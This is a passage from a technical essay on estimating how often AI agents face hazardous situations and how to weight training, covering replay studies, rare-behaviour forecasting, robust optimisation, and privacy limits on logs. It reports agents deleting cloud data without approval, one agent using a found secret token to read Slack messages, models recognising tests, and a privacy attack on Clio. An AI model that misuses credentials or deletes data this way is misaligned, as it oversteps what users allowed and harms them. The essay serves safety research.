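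OpenAI has since replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data from cloud storage without the user's approval, in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's. Both models worked from the same requests, so a change in what users ask for can't explain the difference. By the 1/√*k* rule, the two counts have errors of about 17% and 12%, so chance is unlikely to explain it either.

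The flags also give a rough lower limit on how often such situations arise, because an agent can do serious harm only when it has the opportunity. If Sol's 73 flags were all correct, at least 0.13% of these tasks offered an opportunity for serious misbehaviour. Some of the flagged actions may be reversible, so the limit for hazards in the strict sense could be lower. The counts don't show how many opportunities each model passed up, so Astra may have met fewer hazards than Sol or handled them better.

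In one flagged replay, the agent created the hazard itself. A user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in a running service's settings and used it to read messages on the workplace chat system Slack. Someone counting hazards in the prefixes would probably not have seen one in the request alone. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, although its total across all flags was lower.

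Developers can draw only limited conclusions from the Astra results. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, so these replays were somewhat easier to recognise than those in the earlier test. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. But among tasks where neither Astra nor Sol showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. OpenAI also warns that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers, so the rates don't directly measure safety for the public.

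### Public conversations as a substitute

A developer without suitable logs could replay someone else's. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

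Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. In the six categories most relevant to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat contains little that resembles such work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

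For the cloud agent, a hazard rate estimated from WildChat would probably be near zero, because the chat models in it had no live databases to delete. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of real agent tasks, checked against private traffic. They also found that hiding a model's private reasoning from the grader raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, so outsiders could manage without it. Reasoning should matter even less for a hazard label, which depends on the situation, not the agent's intentions.

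### Hazards too rare to replay

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of never appearing in a million replays. In its experiments, OpenAI could not expect to measure behaviour that occurred in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

This limit affects forecasts of harm more than it affects training weights. Suppose an agent meets a live database in 1 task in 1,000 and damages 1 in 10,000 of those it meets. The damage happens once in ten million tasks, but a million replays include about 1,000 encounters with a live database, enough to estimate the rate of encounters to within about 3%. A replay sample of that size is too small to set the weight only if the hazardous situation itself is extremely rare.

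For such cases, Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling, which favours conversations that are likely to go wrong and needs the same correction as Pinterest's score-guided samples. Suppose a hazard occurs in one conversation in ten million, and the 1% of conversations with the highest risk scores contain 90% of the hazards. The hazard then occurs about once in 111,000 high-scoring conversations, so replaying a million of them would yield about nine cases. But finding a million of them takes a pool of 100 million logs, so stratified sampling reduces the number of replays and labels but not the number of logs. Williams and colleagues add that the method can't reveal risks from new abilities that the model wouldn't use in the old conversations.

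If the conversation is common but the harmful response is rare, the developer can oversample harmful responses instead. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of a model by adding a vector to its activations. With it, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, though these measure how often the model fails, not how often it meets a hazardous situation.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for rare inputs in stages. It generates random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme responses, generates variations of them, and repeats. If each stage keeps the top tenth, four stages reach the most extreme 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the probability of behaviour that extreme. This can take as few as 200 tests. But the random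 prompts come from a mathematical construction, not from users. Eshra and colleagues state that their probabilities are not estimates of how common a behaviour is in deployment, so a developer could use the method to compare agents but not to set weights.

### Extrapolating from small samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) use a test much smaller than deployment to estimate how bad the worst inputs in deployment will be. For each test query, they measure the probability *p* that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This distinguishes a query with a 1% chance of a harmful answer from one with a 0.001% chance, even if neither produces a harmful answer in a single round of testing.

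Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into the score −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer queries.

Suppose 1 query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. On the converted scale, these probabilities become −2.22 and −1.93, so each tenfold step in rarity adds about 0.29. Extending the line by one step gives a 0.6% chance for the worst query in 10,000, and another step gives 2% for the worst in 100,000.

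In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the worst query was forecast by fitting a line to the highest scores. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Forecasts made by fitting a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how many queries would exceed a chosen probability when none in the test set did, which is closer to estimating a hazard rate. For dangerous information, these forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven. In another experiment, they varied a model's standing instructions and forecast how many versions would lead it to choose misaligned multiple-choice answers, such as avoiding shutdown. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell curve.

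An elevenfold error would be harmless if the cloud agent's true hazard rate were 0.01%, since training on even an overestimate of 0.11% would produce the right behaviour. It would be too large if the true rate were near 0.22%. The method measures how close the model comes to misbehaving, so to forecast hazards the developer would need a score for how close a task comes to being hazardous, perhaps based on how many permissions separate the agent from live data. This would be a new use of the method, and its accuracy is unknown.

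Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Even if they do, a small test set can miss a rare kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

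They also built a simple agent environment that isolates this problem. The agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of layouts contain many traps. A test set of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 layouts includes about three on average. When the test set has no trapped layouts, the fitted line describes only the agent's mistakes on safe ones, which may have little to do with how it handles traps. Similarly, thousands of tasks on test databases may be of little use for estimating how often customers will connect the cloud agent to a live database.

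Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the agent so that a line fitted to its mistakes on a small set of layouts also predicts its worst mistakes on a large one. On new layouts, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14 and also made the agent's worst mistakes less severe. But the training sets must be large enough to include trapped layouts in realistic proportions, so the developer must already know roughly how common the traps are.

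## Planning for a range of frequencies

Counting, domain classifiers and replays can each produce a badly wrong hazard rate. Even after using all three, a developer may only be able to say that the cloud agent's rate is probably between 0.05% and 0.45%. The developer still has to choose weights, but can take this uncertainty into account.

### Averaging over the uncertainty

A developer who is unsure of the hazard rate, *h*, can average an agent's deployment loss over every rate that seems possible, weighting each by its probability. The loss is linear in *h*, so this average equals the loss at the mean of *h*. The right rate for setting the training weights is therefore that mean.

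The mean can be well above the median. Suppose the developer thinks the rate is equally likely to be above or below 0.15%, with about a two-thirds chance that it is within a factor of three of that figure. If the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, the beliefs are log-normal and their mean is:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2), with σ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

This gives 0.15% × 1.83, or about 0.27%. The mean is higher than 0.15% because tripling that figure adds 0.3 percentage points, while dividing it by three subtracts only 0.1.

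The cloud agent should ask when it sees the cue if the rate exceeds 0.22%. The median is below this threshold and the mean is above it, so weights based on the median would train the agent to go ahead, while weights based on the mean would train it to ask. There is a 64% chance that the true rate is below the threshold and the questions are needless. But wrongly going ahead does so much more harm than asking needlessly that, even without extra aversion to risk, asking is better, reducing the average loss by about 2,400 units per million tasks.

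The mean depends heavily on high rates that are unlikely to be true. In this example, rates above 1% have only a 4% chance of being true but account for about a quarter of the mean. If the developer could rule them out, the mean would fall to 0.21% and the agent should go ahead. If the spread were tenfold instead of threefold, the mean would be 2.1%. Evidence about how high the rate could be is therefore more useful than a more precise estimate of the median.

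### When a sample contains no hazards

Smoothing keeps a count of zero from producing a weight of zero, by adding *a* imaginary hazardous tasks and *b* imaginary ordinary ones to a sample of *n* tasks with *k* hazards:

estimated rate = (*k* + *a*) / (*n* + *a* + *b*)

This is exactly the mean of the developer's beliefs after seeing the sample, if the earlier beliefs followed a beta distribution. Setting *a* and *b* to 1 treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand. A sample of 1,000 tasks without a hazard then gives an estimate of about 0.1%, and the hazardous weight is 0.005. But a rare hazard is more likely to have a rate of 0.1% than 50%. If similar agents met the hazard in about 1 task in 1,000, the developer could set *a* to 1 and *b* to 999, and the same sample would lower the estimate to 0.05%.

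Smoothing can inflate the total hazard rate when hazards are divided into many kinds. Suppose 10,000 tasks contain ten hazards, spread over ten kinds. Adding one imaginary hazard to each kind doubles the total rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. With 100 kinds, the total would be 1.1%, and the agent would ask when it saw the cue only because the developer had used so many kinds. Sharing one imaginary hazard among all the kinds keeps the total near 0.11%.

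### When the mean is not enough

The mean rate is sufficient only if expected harm is linear in the rate, and it may not be, because harm may be more severe when the rate is higher. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.3%. If losing a database does 10 units of harm at either rate, going ahead is the better choice at the mean rate of 0.2%. But perhaps hazards are common only if customers trust the agent with important systems, so that losing a database does 5 units of harm at the lower rate and 15 at the higher. The average is still 10, but asking on the cue is now better, because most of the expected harm comes from the case where both the rate and the severity are high.

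Attempts with several hazards cause a similar problem. If the developer multiplies together one weight per hazard, the weight for an attempt with two hazards should use the mean of *h*², not the square of the mean. With a threefold spread, the first is 3.3 times as large as the second. The spread also matters if harm grows faster than the number of accidents, for example if a company could survive one lost database but not ten. It matters too if the agent can revise its own estimate of the rate as use accumulates.

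### Minimising the largest regret

A developer who doesn't trust any set of probabilities can plan for a range of rates instead. An agent's regret at a given rate is its loss minus the loss of the best agent for that rate. Under minimax regret, the developer chooses the agent whose largest regret over the range is smallest.

For a range of 0.1% to 0.5%, asking on the cue has a largest regret of 5,490 units per million tasks, at the bottom of the range. Going ahead has a largest regret of 12,550, at the top, so asking is better by this measure. Because both regrets are linear in the rate, this comparison always gives the same answer as training at the midpoint, here 0.3%. An agent that asked at random on 70% of cues would have a smaller largest regret than either, about 3,800, but its users might find it baffling.

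Minimising the largest loss amounts to training at the highest rate in the range, because the losses from asking and from going ahead are both highest there. For a range of 0.01% to 0.3%, this rule makes the agent ask, whereas minimax regret makes it go ahead.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show that minimising the largest error can lead to a poor choice. In their example, a learner must guess either 0.3 or 0.6 for a number that is always 0.1 in one possible world, and 0 or 1 with equal chance in another. No guess can get the average squared error in the second world below 0.25. Minimising the largest error picks 0.6, which is slightly better in that world (0.26 against 0.29) but far worse in the first (0.25 against 0.04). Minimising the largest regret, which is the error above the lowest achievable in each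 world, picks 0.3. Similarly, a rule that minimises the largest error may concentrate training on hazards that no agent could detect.

Using regret can also lead to a poor choice. In another of their examples, one candidate is perfect in the first world and useless in the second. Every other candidate then has a large regret in the first world, so the rule ranks a candidate with errors of 0.5 in the first world and 0.9 in the second above one with errors of just over 0.5 and 0.4.

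Agarwal and Zhang also prove a limit on how much a finite sample adds to the largest regret. The limit is proportional to *B*/√*n*, where *n* is the sample size and *B* is the largest weight that any distribution in the range requires. In the cloud agent's training mix, no weight exceeds 1.25 for any hazard rate up to 25%, so planning for that range takes at most about 1.6 times as many tasks to keep the limit where it would be with a weight of 1. In a mix with only 0.1% hazardous tasks, planning for a rate of 0.5% would require a weight of 5, and therefore about 25 times as many tasks. The proof is for supervised learning, but it suggests that adding hazards to the mix also makes it easier to plan for uncertainty about how often they occur.

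*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests minimax regret in reinforcement learning. In one environment, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner, so an agent that learns to go to the corner scores almost as well as one that learns to find the cheese. In two of the three environments, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of the mazes distinguished the two goals, while 1% was enough in the third. Regret-based training uses an adversary that selects mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the mazes distinguished the goals, and some worked with less. But these methods need a good estimate of the best possible score, and in an environment with keys and chests,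 one that had poor estimates did worse than ordinary training.

These agents see the whole maze, so learning to handle the rare mazes doesn't have to make them worse in the common ones, but the cloud agent can't see whether a task is hazardous. If an adversary could pick any task, and regret were measured against an agent that knew which tasks were hazardous, minimax regret would make the cloud agent ask in about 82% of tasks without a cue. The developer therefore has to restrict the adversary to plausible hazard rates and compare the agent only with others that see the same cue.

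### Group distributionally robust optimisation

With many strata, the developer can't compare every possible agent by hand. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a training algorithm for group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which looks for the model with the lowest loss on its worst group. It repeats four steps:

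1. Draw a group at random, then an example from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the group weights so that they sum to one.
4. Update the model on the example, in proportion to the group's weight.

Groups on which the model does badly gain weight until it improves. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on data with misleading patterns, such as photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. The table gives accuracy on the worst group:

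| Data | No weights | Equal weight per group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity faces | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Pairs of sentences | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points lower than with no weights. On the sentence pairs, equal weights did worse than no weights, apparently because fitting the rarest group made the model worse on the others. Group DRO also needed either strong regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) or stopping training early. Without either, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on the worst-scoring group of faces.

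The standard group DRO algorithm plans for any mixture of the groups, including one made up entirely of hazardous tasks. The cloud agent's cost in its worst group is lowest if it always asks, so the algorithm would train it to ask in every task. To prevent this, the developer could keep the total hazardous weight within the planned range at step 3. The algorithm could then shift weight only among kinds of hazard whose relative frequencies are uncertain. To make it minimise regret instead of cost, the developer would first have to estimate the lowest achievable cost for each mixture and subtract it, which takes extra training.

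### Choosing the range

Planning for a range still requires logs, because the range is itself an estimate, but the logs don't have to establish the exact rate. If the bottom of the range is 0.1%, minimax regret favours asking once the top exceeds 0.34%, so the developer only has to judge whether rates above 0.34% are plausible. Finding only ten hazards in a sample of 10,000 tasks would be enough to rule them out.

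A wide range also gives the most weight to the hazards the developer knows least about. Under the midpoint rule, a hazard nobody has seen, with a range of 0 to 1%, gets five times the weight of one that careful counting has put at 0.1%. Sagawa and colleagues warn that very broad sets of possible distributions lead to overly pessimistic models, which are optimized for implausible cases.

Setting an upper limit on the combined rate of hazards, as well as on the rate of each kind, helps avoid overestimating how common they are. Suppose 10,000 logged tasks contain none of ten kinds of hazard. By the rule of three, each kind could have a rate of up to 0.03%. If the developer plans for all ten at their limits, the total is 0.3%, enough to make the agent ask. But the rule gives the same 0.03% limit for all ten kinds combined, so a total of 0.3% contradicts the developer's data.

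### Whether weights survive long training

All these methods rely on weights, which may have little effect on a large neural network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect had almost disappeared. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, similar to the 78% agreement among models that differed only in their random starting points.

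One of their experiments closely resembles training an agent on a mix with extra hazards. They removed some examples of one class and used weights to compensate. The networks' predictions still favoured the more common class, so changing the mix affected them and weighting did not undo it. Regularisation restored some of the weights' influence, although dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a smaller rerun, also found that the effect of weighting fades.

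A network that can get every training example right doesn't have to trade some errors against others. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved that when a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, importance weights affect the speed of training but not the solution it reaches. When the classes overlap, the weights do determine the solution.

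Whether training weights keep their effect also depends on the loss function. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the weights' fading effect to losses such as cross-entropy, which shrink exponentially as the model grows more confident. With losses that shrink more slowly, the weights still worked, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy. However, the best weight in the case they analysed was about the cube of the usual ratio, so a developer who switches losses can't assume the standard weights are still best.

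*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the negative result to weights that change during training, including those of group DRO. When very wide networks are trained with squared loss until they fit the data perfectly, weighting barely changes the final model. Regularisation changes this only if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse. In the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO likewise did best when the model could not fit every example.

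### What carries over to policy gradients

The research on fading weights is about classifiers with fixed labels. Applying it to policy gradients, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, is an inference.

The same cue appears in the cloud agent's hazardous and ordinary tasks, and no single response to it is best in both, so the tasks overlap. By Xu and colleagues' reasoning, the weights should therefore keep their effect. But if the agent practises the same few hundred staged tasks many times, it may memorise which "prod" databases are live, and then the training tasks no longer overlap. Byrd and Lipton saw something similar when they gave 5% of their training images the wrong label. This made the classes overlap, but the networks could memorise the individual images, and weights still had little effect. Using new tasks and repeating each one fewer times should reduce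 the risk of memorisation.

Policy-gradient training can also ignore weights for reasons of its own. In a common method called GRPO, the agent attempts each task several times, and the training algorithm scores each attempt by its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward for the task) / (standard deviation for the task)

If all attempts at a task get the same reward, every advantage is zero, whatever the weight. So if an agent has already learned from the raw mix to ask on every cue, adding weights later would give it no signal to stop.

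Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how severe the harm is. Asking is 9 units better than going ahead in a hazardous task and 1 unit worse in an ordinary one, but the division makes these two gaps the same size. Even with the correct importance weights, the cloud agent would then learn to ask only when danger was more than 50% likely, instead of more than 10%. The developer could fix this by multiplying the weight on hazardous tasks by 9 or by leaving out the division.

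The closest experiment on language models is in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026). They grouped mathematics problems by how often the model solved them, and multiplied the advantages by a capped weight that grew with each group's recent loss. On three sizes of the Qwen3 model, the share of problems solved at least once in eight tries was 9% to 13% higher, in relative terms, than without the weights. In a smaller test, accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% without weights, 37.7% with ordinary group DRO, and 39.6% with a version that smoothed the losses over time. The ordinary form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while the smoothed version spread it over about 24.

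Group weights can therefore change what a policy-gradient run learns. But Panaganti and colleagues report their main results from the best checkpoint of each run, so we can't tell from them whether the effect would fade with longer training. The experiment also used mathematics problems, which have fixed right answers, so it doesn't test a choice like the cloud agent's, where the best action depends on how common the hazard is.

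### Correcting partly or not at all

A developer can also correct for only part of the enrichment. One method in Kimura and Hino's survey raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 1 gives the full correction and 0 gives none. The method is meant to keep large weights from destabilising training, which is hardly a problem in a training mix with extra hazards.

With two strata, choosing λ is another way of choosing a hazard rate. If the developer's estimate is 0.15%, setting λ to ½ gives weights of 0.087 and 1.117, which imply a rate of 1.9%. To match the belief mean of 0.27%, λ would have to be about 0.88. A seemingly moderate λ can therefore be far more cautious than the developer's uncertainty justifies.

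A better argument for partial correction is that training is imperfect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if situations that distinguish the right goal from a wrong one make up no more than a share ε of training, an agent can pursue the wrong goal in all of them and still score within ε of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. Full correction reduces the cloud agent's hazardous tasks to 0.1% of the objective. A training run that stops slightly short of the best score could then leave the agent handling these tasks badly, even after practising on thousands of them. Giving hazards more weight makes such failures lower the score more, but it also moves the threshold for asking, so the developer would have to check for needless questions.

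Training on the uncorrected mix still implies a combined assumption about how often hazards occur and how much loss an error causes. In *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012), a classifier's total loss depends on the number of examples in each class multiplied by the loss from errors in that class. The cloud agent's mix therefore matches a loss of about 2,250 units at a hazard rate of 0.1% and a loss of about 224 units at a rate of 1% equally well. A developer who wants that much caution can state the rate and the loss separately, so that others can check the rate against logs and debate the loss.

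## Whether the logs that privacy allows are representative

Developers can sample, classify or replay only the tasks that privacy rules let them keep and analyse. To apply the hazard rate they measure in these tasks to all deployed tasks, they have to assume that the tasks they can't see are similar.

OpenAI's deployment simulation shows how much traffic may be missing from the logs. Williams and colleagues excluded business, API and Codex traffic, employees, users who had opted out of having their data improve models, Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT keeps out of the user's history), and any conversation with an attached file. They say their rates are most representative of the traffic that remained. They tested their forecasts against later traffic filtered in the same way, so the test doesn't show whether the rates hold elsewhere. The lack of API and Codex traffic is a serious gap for estimating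 hazards, because agents with access to live systems mostly run through the API or a coding product.

The visible logs seem to be representative only of common tasks, which people ask for much the same way everywhere. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai with two public collections. Coding accounted for 15% to 25% of conversations in each of the three, but the other leading uses differed markedly. For example, WildChat had many requests for image-generation prompts, while the other collection had more conversations that tested a model's limits. Hazardous situations are far rarer than any of these uses, so the visible logs may not show how often they occur elsewhere.

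### What providers can keep

The main terms in late 2026 were:

| Traffic | Does the provider keep the content? | Does it train on the content? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude consumer plans | Yes | Unless the user opts out |
| OpenAI API, standard terms | Usually up to 30 days | Only if the customer opts in |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | No, with narrow exceptions | Only if the customer opts in |
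| Anthropic API, most capable models | 30 days | Only with permission |
| Anthropic API, other models | Not by default | Only with permission |

The API terms come from OpenAI's documentation and Anthropic's *API and data retention*. The training terms for consumer plans come from *Does ChatGPT train on your data?* and *Does Claude train on your data?*, two pages by BAA Atlas, a site that tracks such policies.

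Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its most capable models since June 9, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it expects the rule to be unpopular but considers it essential for catching attacks that span several requests. When customers use these models through Amazon's or Google's own cloud services, the retained data stays with the cloud provider.

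Permission to keep a log for safety monitoring may not cover using it for training. A hazard rate calculated from these logs contains almost no information about any one customer, but it affects the next model through the training weights. A developer would have to decide, probably with lawyers, whether this use counts as training on customer data.

Customers with zero data retention are a selected group. OpenAI has to approve each of them, and customers who want their data stored outside the United States must first get approval for this kind of control. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. Anthropic also offers zero retention for Claude Code to qualified enterprise accounts, so logs can miss coding agents too. It may ask other Claude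 Code users to share a transcript, but it never asks organisations with zero retention. Zero retention has never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, so visible traffic leans towards consumers.

How an agent works also affects whether its traffic is visible. At Anthropic, zero retention can cover an agent that operates a customer's own computer, but not one that runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. The agent on the customer's computer is more likely to be able to reach a live database. However, zero retention also doesn't cover a connector that lets agents use outside services, so the rule doesn't neatly separate dangerous tasks from safe ones.

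Hidden traffic could be more or less hazardous than visible traffic. Banks and hospitals have more live systems that an agent could damage, but they may also give agents narrower permissions, which remove the hazard by making the dangerous action impossible. A small company without a security team may be more likely to give an agent full access. Severity may also differ, because an hour's outage probably costs a bank more than it costs a hobbyist.

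### How far the visible rate can be off

The true hazard rate is an average of the visible and hidden rates, weighted by their shares of traffic:

true rate = (visible share × visible rate) + (hidden share × hidden rate)

Suppose a developer can see 60% of tasks, and 1 in 10,000 of those is hazardous, while 10 in 10,000 of the hidden 40% are. The true rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10, or 4.6 in 10,000. If the developer used the visible rate, the training weight on hazardous situations would be 4.6 times too small.

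A larger sample doesn't reduce this error. A million visible tasks would contain about 100 hazards, so the developer could estimate the hazard rate among visible tasks to within about 10%, but that rate would still differ from the rate across all tasks.

The cloud agent's visible rate is 0.1%, and it should ask when it sees the warning cue if the true rate exceeds 0.22%. With 40% of traffic hidden, the true rate exceeds that threshold if the hidden rate is more than about four times the visible one. If the hidden rate were ten times the visible one, the true rate would be 0.46%, and weights based on visible logs would train the agent to go ahead when it should ask.

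Changes in retention terms can also look like changes in the hazard rate. In the example with 4.6 hazards per 10,000 tasks, if half of the hidden traffic became visible, the measured rate would rise from 1 to 3.25 per 10,000, even though nobody was using the agent differently. Anthropic's terms have changed in both directions within a few months. After introducing the 30-day rule, it promised eligible customers zero retention on two of the affected models until its new safeguards were ready.

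Without any assumption about the hidden 40% of tasks, the visible logs contain no information about them, so their hazard rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the visible rate is 0.1%, the overall rate is between 0.06% and 40.06%. The width of this range always equals the hidden share.

The lower limit can still be useful. If the visible rate were above 0.37%, the true rate would be above 0.22% even with no hazards in the hidden traffic, so the cloud agent should ask. The developer can never conclude from visible logs alone that the agent should go ahead, because the hidden 40% of tasks could all be hazardous. Planning for the whole range would make the agent far too cautious. Of the three behaviours compared earlier, asking in every task has the smallest maximum regret for rates between 0.06% and 40.06%, so the developer would end up with the same agent that the raw training mix produces.

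A narrower range requires an assumption. If the developer assumes that hazards are at most ten times as common in hidden traffic as in visible traffic, the upper limit stays below 0.22% only when less than about 13% of traffic is hidden.

Account records can make such an assumption more credible. OpenAI's terms treat account information and usage statistics separately from customer content, so a provider may know which industries its hidden customers belong to without seeing their tasks. Suppose small companies account for 90% of visible tasks and have a hazard rate of 0.05%, while regulated companies account for the other 10% and have a rate of 0.55%. The visible average is then 0.1%. If regulated companies account for 80% of hidden tasks and the same two rates apply, the hidden rate is 0.45% and the true rate is 0.24%, just enough to change the cloud agent's best behaviour. This correction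 assumes that banks with zero retention use agents the same way as banks without it, but some banks probably chose zero retention because they wanted to use agents on more sensitive systems.

### What Clio's clusters leave out

Even where a provider keeps conversations, its staff may not be free to read them. Tamkin and colleagues describe Clio, a system that Anthropic built to study such conversations and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

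1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. Software converts the summaries into numerical vectors and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, based on a sample of its summaries.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

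Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy for analysts to browse. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics were known, it put 94% into the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

The method suits common uses better than rare hazards. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio "is not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns." At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about ten hazards. If they formed their own cluster, a minimum cluster size of 50 would remove it. More likely, they would end up in a large cluster about freeing disk space, with a description that doesn't mention live data. A developer could instead have the model mark each conversation as hazardous or not in the first step and then count the marks, but this would only cover hazards that the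 instructions name.

Clio's published results also exclude business customers. For safety work, Anthropic runs a version of Clio without the minimum sizes or the final check. Its results can be traced to individual accounts, so only a few authorised staff can see them. This version is better suited to finding rare hazards. It covers some API traffic but excludes certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

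The safety version can also help find a detector's mistakes. Anthropic gave each conversation in a random sample a second score for how concerning it was, then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), and the disagreements showed where the classifiers might be wrong. The classifiers had often flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A developer could look for a hazard detector's false positives in the same way, without reading every flagged session.

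Clio's privacy protections depend on models following instructions and can fail. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio that contained synthetic medical conversations mixed with real conversations from WildChat. Knowing only a target's age, sex and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations, and nearly all of their confident answers were right. The attack succeeded less often when the system analysed more conversations. It did not involve Anthropic's live system or real patients' records.

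Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and told the researchers that it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. It also commissioned an outside audit for a pilot programme that lets external researchers use the system. Anthropic reported that the auditors were "unable to reidentify any users or find any violation of our threat model." Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider the kind of attacker they studied, and that wider access makes such an attacker more plausible. The two results are compatible, because a system that withstands attacks under one set of assumptions may still be vulnerable under another.

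This dispute is mainly about providers sharing descriptions of conversations with outsiders. A single hazard rate that stays inside the company reveals much less. Still, customers who have refused to let a provider keep their data may want a privacy guarantee that doesn't depend on how well a model follows instructions.

### Counting a hazard named in advance

Differential privacy provides such a guarantee by adding random noise to results before anyone sees them. Take any two sets of logs that differ by one session. For every possible set of results, differential privacy requires:

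probability with the session ≤ e^ε × (probability without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two sets of logs swapped. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, adding or removing a session can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. δ allows a tiny probability that the guarantee fails, typically around one in a million.

The usual way to make a count differentially private is to add noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. One session can change the number of hazardous sessions by at most one, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε, which gives it a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 1, that is about 1.4 sessions. If the logs contain 100 hazardous sessions, the sampling error is 10%, and adding noise of 1.4% raises the combined error only to 10.1%. The size of the noise doesn't depend on how many ordinary sessions the logs contain.

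Protecting a whole user requires more noise. If one person can have up to 100 sessions in the logs, removing that person could change the count by 100, so the noise must be 100 times as large. Its standard deviation would be about 141 events, which would make a count of 100 useless. With 10,000 hazards in the logs, the same noise would again add an error of only 1.4%, but the developer would need 100 times as many sessions.

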